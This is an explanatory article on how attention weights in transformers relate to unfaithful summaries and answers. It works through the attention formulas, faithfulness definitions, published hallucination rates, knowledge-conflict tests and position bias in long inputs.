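# Attention to context in transformers and unfaithful summaries and answers

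## What are attention, context and faithfulness in a language model?

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, use an operation called attention to move information from one word of a text to another. People often give such a model a document to summarize or a passage to answer a question about, and the text they supply is called the context. Sometimes the output contradicts the context or adds things it does not contain, which researchers call contextual hallucination. A popular explanation is that the model gives the context too little attention and relies instead on what it learned in training or on the words it has already produced.

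Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "attention" means. Inside a transformer, attention is a set of numbers that anyone with access to the model's internals can read. In everyday speech, paying attention to a document means making use of it. The numbers may not match how much the model uses the document, and understanding why requires some knowledge of what the numbers do.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

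A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure picks one, for example by taking the most probable or drawing at random, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. When a model summarizes an article, its input from the second run on contains the article, the request and its own earlier output, and it processes all three with the same mechanisms.

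The model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At first this vector reflects little more than which token it is. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that a model with no further layers could only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Text before the current token could not affect the prediction. Attention removes that limit, and in a standard transformer an article can influence the summary only through attention.

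### One attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its basic unit of attention is the head, which multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one. A mask blocks later tokens so that a prediction cannot depend on text that comes after it. The head divides these scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weights, which are all positive and sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the products.

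With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The dot products are divided by √d to help training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

Suppose the text so far is "lift failed so", and the head is updating the position of "so", whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys have four numbers each, so √d is 2. The value vectors have only two numbers each, to keep the sum short.

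| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| failed | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| so | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × (3, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (2.09, 0.58). If "lift" and "failed" came from an article and the model generated "so", the attention mass on the article (the sum of the weights on its tokens) would be 0.91.

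If the value vector of "lift" is changed to (0, 0), its weight is still 0.665, since the weights depend only on queries and keys, but the token contributes nothing and the output falls to (0.09, 0.58). Elhage and colleagues make the general point that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. Similar cases occur in real models, where many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token (often the first) that carries little meaning. A head also cannot attend to nothing, because its weights must sum to 1, so any weight the context loses must go to other tokens.

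### Layers, and two sources of knowledge

A layer runs many heads side by side. The original transformer had eight per layer and six layers in each of its two halves; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each head converts its result back to full length and adds it to the vector at the current position. After the heads comes a feed-forward layer, which adds a contribution of its own. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its update at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

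h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))
h(ℓ) = h′ + FF(h′)

where h is the residual stream and FF the feed-forward layer. The vector that comes out of the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything that any layer has added. One more matrix and one more softmax turn it into next-token probabilities.

After a few layers, the vector at a given position no longer describes only its own token, which matters for anyone who measures attention. For example, an earlier head may have added information about the article to the vector at the question mark of a user's question. A later head can then get that information from the question mark while giving the article itself almost no weight.

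The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) noted that these layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed treating them as a memory. In their account, each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second raises the probability of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. They sampled 160 rows of the first matrix from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each row most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every row, such as fragments about television shows or fragments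 ending in a time range. In the upper layers, the token most favoured by a row of the second matrix matched the actual next token after the matching first-matrix row's top fragment up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

That rate is low and the model is small, and the experiment shows stored associations between patterns and next words more than stored facts. Later work has gone further. In Barez and colleagues' summary, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve factual knowledge. This division is only a tendency, since the matrices inside the attention heads are also learned in training.

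A model answering a question about a passage can draw on the context, which arrives through attention, and on parametric knowledge, or memory, which is stored in the weights during training. The model adds the contributions of both together. When the two sources favour different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and they have not agreed on which source usually prevails. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists studies in which models rely on memory, studies in which they follow the documents, and one in which they followed a coherent context when it was the only evidence but favoured memory when the context held evidence for each side. The outcome may depend partly on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts do little harm where a task needs little knowledge and substantial harm where it needs a lot.

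### Faithfulness and factuality

Take an invented news item: "The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Monday after a lift failed. Engineers expect it to reopen on Thursday." Three sentences from possible summaries:

- "A lift failure has closed the Eiffel Tower." The article supports this.
- "The Eiffel Tower will reopen on Tuesday." The article contradicts this.
- "The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, has closed." The article does not mention 1889, but the date is right.

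Faithfulness is agreement with the context, and factuality is agreement with the world. The 1889 sentence is factual but unfaithful. If the newspaper had got the reopening day wrong, a summary that repeated "Thursday" would be faithful but false. Evidence is the part of the context that supports the correct answer. For a question about when the tower reopens, the evidence is the article's closing sentence.

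*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination in summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that nobody could infer from it. In one example, a model correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, although the article never stated the year. The journalist who wrote the reference summary had also added it. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they are true, but noted that the field had no consensus.

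Hallucination still has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition changes what counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the difference formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the output. Under a faithfulness criterion, the output is a hallucination if it contains any claim c that R does not entail. Under a factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination only if R contradicts some claim or some specific claim is untrue. A true claim that R neither entails nor contradicts therefore counts as an error under the first criterion but not the second. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the annotators of FaithBench, a set of summaries with human labels, used a separate label, "benign", for content that world knowledge supported but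 the article did not.

The term contextual hallucination usually covers both the Tuesday sentence and the 1889 sentence. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use it for outputs that are inaccurate even though the context contained the correct facts, and they mainly have errors like "Tuesday" in mind. The distinction matters for the attention hypothesis. The date 1889 must have come from memory, so neglect of the article is at least a plausible cause. "Tuesday" could come from a model that gave plenty of weight to the right sentence and then garbled it. Maynez and colleagues similarly suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor representation of the document and extrinsic ones from a decoder that behaves like an open-ended text generator.

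### Two readings of "insufficient attention"

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hypothesis in its current wording, describing "insufficient attention to context" as a cause of unfaithful text. In its leading example, Meta's LLaMA model receives a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, the model predicts "Two", which was right before the 2022 final. *Coherence boosting* (Malkin, Wang and Jojic, 2021) had earlier used similar wording in its subtitle, which describes a pretrained model as "not paying enough attention".

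Shi and colleagues did not report any attention weights. They ran the model with the document and again without it, and compared the probabilities:

p(next token | document, question, output so far) / p(next token | question, output so far)

If the ratio is 1 for every token, the document has made no difference. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the document raises the probability of "Three" from 0.05 to 0.30 and lowers that of "Two" from 0.70 to 0.50. "Three" is now six times as likely as before, but "Two" is still more likely. Attention is insufficient here in the loose sense that the output depends too weakly on the context. To remedy this, Shi and colleagues propose context-aware decoding, which amplifies the difference the document makes without changing any attention heads. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also test dependence using only the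 model's outputs. They remove the key information from a passage and count how often the model still gives the correct answer when it should decline to answer. They call such answers internal knowledge leakage.

Chuang and colleagues use "attention" to mean attention weights. They hypothesize that contextual hallucinations are related to the share of attention weight that heads give to the context rather than to the model's own output, and they compute that share from the heads. Other authors conflate attention weights with how much the output depends on the source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) observes that attention favours nearby words and concludes that this "insufficient attention can directly contribute to faithfulness hallucinations". That conclusion requires the output to depend too little on the source, but the observation is only about weights.

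A common way to test the literal version is to turn the weights into a score for each sentence and check whether the score separates unfaithful sentences from faithful ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. If two unfaithful sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two faithful ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the unfaithful sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Some papers, including Chuang and colleagues', multiply the figure by 100.

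A high AUROC would show that attention weights correlate with faithfulness, but not that low weights cause the errors. When a model writes "completed in 1889", the article contains nothing about the date, so the heads may give the article little weight because the model is already drawing on memory. A low weight also doesn't imply that the output depends only weakly on a token. A token with a weight of 0.05 can decide the output if its value vector is large and favours "Thursday", and the model can also get the article's content indirectly, by attending to a question mark whose representation already includes it. Conversely, a head can give the evidence most of its weight and the model can still give a different answer, if the feed-forward layers add more in favour of that answer.

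## How often do summaries and answers depart from the text supplied?

Published error rates for summaries and answers based on a supplied text range from about 2% to nearly 80%. Some of that range reflects improvements in models, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers count as an error and who judges it. A 3% error rate can mean 3% of individual facts or 3% of whole summaries, and the judges may be people or another language model.

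### Error rates

The highest rates come from the oldest measurements. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary, and asked three annotators to mark whatever the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word. By this measure, between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four neural models were hallucinated. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%. For the best of the four models, more than 90% of the hallucinations were false as well as unsupported.

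The journalists' own summaries did no better, at 77%. In XSum the reference summary is the article's introductory sentence, which often contains a name or date that appears nowhere else in the article. A model trained on such pairs learns to add these details even when the article lacks them, so the XSum rates partly reflect the training data. The training data doesn't fully explain the rates, though, because only 7% of the journalists' summaries had intrinsic errors. *FEQA* (2020) also found that models trained on XSum more often added material, while models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay close to the article's wording, more often contradicted the article.

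Many current systems retrieve passages and put them into the prompt of a general-purpose chat model, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 responses from six chat models of 2023. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarized news, or wrote an overview of a restaurant or bar from a structured record and some customer reviews. Two annotators marked the unfaithful spans in each response. The paper's counts give these shares of responses with at least one marked span:

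| Model | Questions | Business overviews | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% |

Niu and colleagues separate conflicts with the context from baseless additions. Additions were much more common, especially in answers to questions. They count as errors even when they are true, because models in RAG applications are usually instructed not to go beyond the references.

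Those rates are probably too low. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, note that when other annotators relabelled 408 of the RAGTruth responses, the number of unfaithful spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for the whole evaluation split of 2,675 responses and report "1.68× more hallucination cases". A language model flagged 1,546 responses where its output conflicted with the original labels, and two of the paper's authors reviewed each one. People who start from a list of suspected errors may judge more strictly than people without one, but strictness alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in marked spans.

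Counting by fact gives much smaller numbers. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, had 14 models summarize 1,278 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They used GPT-3.5 to split each summary into single facts and then to decide whether the article entailed each fact. The score of a summary y is

f(y) = (facts in y that the article does not entail) / (all facts in y)

and a model's score is the average over its summaries. GPT-4 scored 3%, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 2%, and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, scored 70%. A low rate per fact is compatible with a fairly high rate per summary. If a summary states ten facts, each with an independent 3% chance of being unsupported, 26% of summaries will contain at least one error. The gaps between the best models also mean little, because GPT-3.5's verdicts matched human labels on only 91% of a sample of 100 facts. A judge that is wrong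 about 9% of the time can't reliably separate 2% from 3%.

Ravichander and colleagues also sorted 100 unsupported statements by hand, all from the better-scoring models. They classed 83 as intrinsic and 17 as extrinsic, and 11 of the 17 came from one small model, OLMo 7B. On XSum, extrinsic errors had been far more common. The dataset probably explains part of the reversal, as *FEQA* would predict, and stronger models may also invent less. The result seems harder to reconcile with RAGTruth, which uses some of the same CNN/Daily Mail articles, but the two studies define their categories differently. A wrong conclusion drawn from the article's own contents can count as intrinsic, while Niu and colleagues class inferred details as baseless information.

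The main public source for newer models is a ranking by Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations. In late 2025 it switched to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, because the leading models had similar scores on the old one. Vectara instructs the models to use only the passage and not to infer anything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3% of its summaries. Several stronger reasoning models had higher rates, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10% and Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%. Rates were also higher for long and technical articles. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult articles. The company therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarized.

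The leaderboard judges summaries with Vectara's own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which scores each one between 0 and 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. Yu and colleagues tested HHEM against both sets of revised RAGTruth labels. On the 408 responses, every response it flagged was unfaithful, but it caught only 27% of the unfaithful ones. On the larger set it caught 61%, and 89% of its flags were correct. If those figures carried over to the leaderboard, a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate between 15% and 37%. They may not carry over, since the RAGTruth responses come from 2023 models and Yu and colleagues were promoting their own detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, co-written by Vectara staff, discusses HHEM's limits and proposes a language-model judge guided by human labels.

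### What summaries leave out

A summary can pass all of these tests and still omit what its reader needs. "A lift failure has closed the Eiffel Tower" is faithful to the invented news item about the tower, but someone with tickets for Friday also needed to know that engineers expect it to reopen on Thursday. Faithfulness scores reflect only errors in what the output states, so they don't penalize missing facts. Maynez and colleagues point out that anyone can game an entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. Ravichander and colleagues state that their metrics don't measure coverage, meaning whether the response contains everything it should.

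Maynez and colleagues describe work from 2018 that measured coverage by writing questions from a human reference summary and checking whether the model's summary contained the answers. Their own faithfulness test does the reverse, generating questions from the model's summary and looking for the answers in the article. Coverage is harder to judge because every summary must omit something, and somebody must decide which facts matter. Vectara's prompt, for example, caps summaries at 20% of the article's length. The error rates above don't reflect any such judgment, so they can't show how often models omit relevant material. This leaves a gap in the evidence on the attention hypothesis, because omission is the failure that neglect of the context would most directly produce.

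A few omissions produce unfaithful statements. Besides summaries, Ravichander and colleagues examined simplifications, where the model rewrites a text in easier language. Of 100 unsupported statements, 7 were unsupported because the model had deleted something from the text. Dropping "new" from "only new users are eligible" would have that effect.

### Swapping the answer in the passage

To test question answering, researchers can change the passage and check whether the answer changes too. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual form of this test.

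1. Take a question and a passage containing the answer, and keep the pair if the answer is a person, place, organization, date or number.
2. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with something of the same type, drawn at random from the answers to other questions.
3. Drop the questions that the model got wrong with the original passage.
4. Ask the remaining questions with the altered passage, and record whether the model gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

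In their example, the passage now says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answers "Germany". Longpre and colleagues summarize the results as a memorization ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, M is 20/70, or 29%.

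They tested T5, a Google model, after training it on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. M was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. The model therefore kept to the original answer mostly when that answer had appeared in this training. On questions from the training set, M rose from below 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Later papers often test new decoding methods on the altered Natural Questions passages, under the name NQ-Swap.

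Training practice explains much of this. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with one retrieved passage per question, and some of those passages did not contain the answer. M rose as retrieval got worse, presumably because training on useless passages rewards answering from memory. When they added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, M on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained to read several passages at once rarely answered from memory, with M below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA.

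A low M doesn't guarantee careful use of the passage, though. The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues looked at 40 of these and found that nearly half were not in the passage. For example, given a passage stating that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated it as "the oiled bird". *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that M can be low because the model never knew the original answer. The third step does not rule this out, since the model may have read that answer in the original passage.

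### When the passage is wrong

The opposite failure is easy to produce in more recent models. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used the same kind of swap on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each question came with one altered passage and four that did not contain the answer, and the models could decline to answer. Across five ways of handling refusals, the models gave 2,350 answers, of which 59.6% repeated the planted entity, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct.

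Longpre and colleagues' formula gives an M of about 7% for those figures. The comparison with T5 is loose because the three models could answer few of these questions from memory, getting only 12.0% right without any passages. The experiment does clearly show that the output depends strongly on the context. When explicitly instructed to decline if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the answer was missing, and 41.6% when a false answer was present.

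Setiawan did not test large models, but cites work by Xie and colleagues (2024) in which such models readily followed passages that contradicted their memory, provided the passages were coherent and convincing. If so, models in earlier tests sometimes kept to their original answers because the replacement answers had been crudely swapped into the passages. A side experiment by Longpre and colleagues is consistent with this. When they replaced a number or date with a name, so that the passage made no sense, T5 kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from its training set.

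The two tests score the same behaviour in opposite ways. A model that answers "Taiwan" passes Longpre and colleagues' test because the answer agrees with the context. Setiawan would count both "Taiwan" and "Germany" as failures, reasoning that the model should have noticed a problem and declined. By the definition of faithfulness used here, the 59.6% are faithful but false answers. The prompts also told the models to answer only from the passages. Setiawan acknowledges that telling a model to decline when the context is insufficient is not the same as telling it to check whether the context is correct.

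Whether ignoring the context is a fault depends on what the context is for. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Only the company's documents can settle that, and what the model remembers about similar plans could mislead it. The model should also rely on the context for facts that have changed since training. If the user wants the truth and the passage might be mistaken or planted, the model shouldn't follow it blindly, but it needs some independent reason to doubt it. Setiawan tried comparing the answer with the one the model gives when it sees no passages, and declining to answer if a confident memory disagrees. This cut answers to misleading questions from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut answers to questions with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%.

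Irrelevant context is a simpler case, because the model should ignore it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The overall accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.9 points, up or down, after a correction for sampling noise. For the least stable model, that average was 13.6 points. On one benchmark, Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. Context can evidently influence a model enough to do harm even when it contains no claims.

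### Errors that need no neglect

Models can make some common errors by joining the wrong details, without overlooking anything in the text. One sentence in a RAGTruth passage says that 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model advised booking "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which joins the wider range to the claim about picture quality. In the XSum study, one model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when summarizing an article that mentions both Khan and the mayor, who was then Boris Johnson.

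Wrong inferences are similar. In RAGTruth's business records, an empty field means nobody entered the information, but some models took it to mean "no" and wrote, in effect, that the restaurant lacked the feature. They had to use the field to make that mistake. Ravichander and colleagues list unsupported inference as a separate source of error for tasks with a supplied text. Wrong entities and wrong predicates were common among the errors they classed as intrinsic.

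In other cases, the output is the same whether the model neglected part of the text or garbled it. Yu and colleagues describe an invented policy under which only the free trial qualifies for an extension, only new users with verified identity are eligible, and eligible users may request one extension of seven days. A correct statement of who can extend what needs all three conditions, and each is in a different sentence. A model that writes "the policy applies to all users" may have neglected the sentence about new users or garbled it, as with "Tuesday" in the Eiffel Tower example. It is therefore unclear how many of the errors that Ravichander and colleagues classed as intrinsic (83% of the total) involve neglect.

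## Why does relevant text lose attention in a long input?

Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so the weight on a relevant sentence depends on everything else in the input. A head can compute the same score for the sentence in a short prompt and a long one, yet give it far less weight in the long one. This is one way a model could fail to use relevant text. The loss of weight depends partly on the amount of other text, and even more on how closely that text matches the head's query.

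### How tokens compete

Treat the evidence as a single token with score s*, and let s_j be the scores of the other tokens. The softmax gives the evidence the weight

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

Suppose the evidence has a score of 6 and each irrelevant filler token has a score of −3. Their exponentials are 403.4 and 0.05. A rival is a token that matches the query as well as the evidence does, such as a different reopening day in an older article about the Eiffel Tower.

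| Other tokens | Sum of their exponentials | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fillers | 49.8 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 fillers | 497.9 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 fillers and three rivals at 6 | 1,260.1 | 0.24 |

Increasing the filler from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly halves the weight on the relevant token. Adding three rivals that score as high as the relevant token, instead of the extra filler, lowers the weight further, to 0.24. Deleting all the filler would then raise it only to 0.25. With these scores, one rival takes as much weight as about 8,100 filler tokens (e⁹), because its score is 9 higher than theirs.

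The evidence survives 1,000 fillers because its score is 9 higher than theirs. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that such gaps can't protect it at every length. If n tokens have scores within a range of width δ, the weight α of any one of them satisfies

(1/n) · exp(−δ/θ) ≤ α ≤ (1/n) · exp(δ/θ)

where θ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores and is normally 1. The upper bound holds because the numerator of the softmax is at most the exponential of the highest score, while the denominator is at least n times the exponential of the lowest. For a fixed δ, every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which they call dispersion. They also proved that δ has a ceiling in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, however long the input. So for any small number ε, all the weights of a head that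 attends to the whole input fall below ε once n exceeds exp(δ/θ)/ε.

How soon this matters depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, ranging from 2.3 to 14.8. With a δ of 5.7, no token in a 4,000-token input can have an attention weight above about 0.07. With a δ of 14.8, a weight close to 1 is possible under the bound until the input is more than two million tokens long.

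The researchers also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. It put nearly all its attention weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weights drifted towards uniform as the researchers kept doubling the number of items. Setting the temperature θ to zero would put all the weight on the highest score, but on large inputs the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item, so they propose adjusting θ to the input.

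### Lost in the middle

Accuracy also depends on where the evidence is in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and they varied its position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve and was highest when the answer was near the start or the end. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it could drop by more than 20%, and in the worst case it was lower than with no passages (56.1%). The model scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer.

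In a simpler test, the models had to return the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but several other models again did worst when the pair they needed was in the middle. Putting the query before the list as well as after it made models nearly perfect at this task, presumably because the causal mask otherwise stops the list items from attending to a query that comes after them. Repeating the query hardly changed the pattern with the Wikipedia passages.

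Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not attention weights, although later papers often cite them as showing that models "attend less" to the middle. *Found in the Middle* (2024) examined the weights and found that, averaged over tokens, layers and heads, they also form a U, with more weight on documents near the start and end. The U remained after the researchers shuffled the documents, so it doesn't depend on what the documents contain.

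### Why the start and end have an advantage

The start has an advantage because causal masking hides later tokens from each position. If every position in the earlier example, "lift failed so", spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the three tokens contribute equally to the vector at "so" after one layer. In the second layer, "so" averages the vectors from all three positions, which gives "lift" more weight because it is part of all three vectors, while "so" is part of only one.

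| Share of the final vector at "so" | lift | failed | so |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. They suggest that attention sinks arise in the same way.

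Position encoding, the signal that tells a transformer the order of its tokens, has the opposite effect. Common schemes lower the scores of distant tokens. One subtracts a fixed amount m from the score for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues found that, with this scheme, influence after t layers peaks at a distance of about t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a larger m moves it towards the end.

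That gives a single peak, not a U. In Wu and colleagues' small trained networks, a U appeared only when the training data always placed the answer first or last. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U appears even without training. Wu and colleagues' analysis left out the residual stream, which preserves each position's old vector. The last row of the table adds a crude imitation of the residual stream and shows a U.

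Chowdhury measured how strongly the final vector of an untrained 24-layer model responded to small changes in each input token. The response followed a U-shaped curve, strongest at the start and end of the input and weakest in the middle. The curve was nearly identical with and without rotary position embedding, the scheme that most current models use, and pretraining preserved its overall shape. In the untrained model, though, only the very last token has the advantage at the end, so a passage a few hundred tokens earlier doesn't benefit. Chowdhury suggests that training spreads this advantage to earlier tokens, but does not claim that the bias is insurmountable or that this measure tracks retrieval accuracy.

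### Position and faithfulness in summaries

If models make poor use of the middle of a long input, their summaries might also misstate it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had several models summarize groups of documents, usually five at a time. They used an automatic judge to score each summary sentence against every document, then assigned the sentence to the document that supported it best. This way, a document doesn't count as misstated just because the summary barely mentions it. On four of the six datasets, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first or last.

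A second test supports the idea less well. Wan and colleagues reordered the documents so that the most important ones came at the start, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o summarize each version. The faithfulness scores were:

| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
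| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Putting the important documents in the middle gave the lowest score on only two datasets and the highest on two others, although Wan and colleagues say in their abstract that models are less faithful with that placement. Position had the largest effect on SummHay, where each input has 100 documents and about 88,000 words. The start was the worst place on that dataset, and the end was by far the best. Wan and colleagues think that models shift their focus towards the end as the input grows, which is plausible, but they didn't measure attention weights.

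### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models do not fit the simple U-shaped curve well. *HELMET* (2024) found that, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favour the most recent text and often do better with evidence in the middle than at the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews studies in which position bias varies with the model, the length and the task. One of these studies, from 2025, found that the bias has only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval settings, where a poor position reduces the influence of distracting passages as well as useful ones.

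The text around a passage can matter more than the passage's position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other problems and their solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the test problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. With the same amount of unrelated prose, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Across the five models in the first round of tests, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end.

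Filler made of solved problems hardly affected three of four newer models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6), whose accuracy in the middle of the input was within 6 points of their accuracy at the end. When the filler consisted of unsolved problems, all four models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. Some of that drop may reflect confusion about the task, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because it isn't obvious which of many unanswered questions the user wants answered. They also used only 50 problems per condition, so differences of a few points are meaningless.

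The best models can now pick out the right passage among similar ones in very long inputs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes OpenAI's eight-needle test, in which a long conversation contains eight identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in March 2026, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Simon Willison notes on his weblog that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens. Outsiders can't inspect Astra's weights, so they can't tell whether it succeeds by keeping more attention on the right reply.

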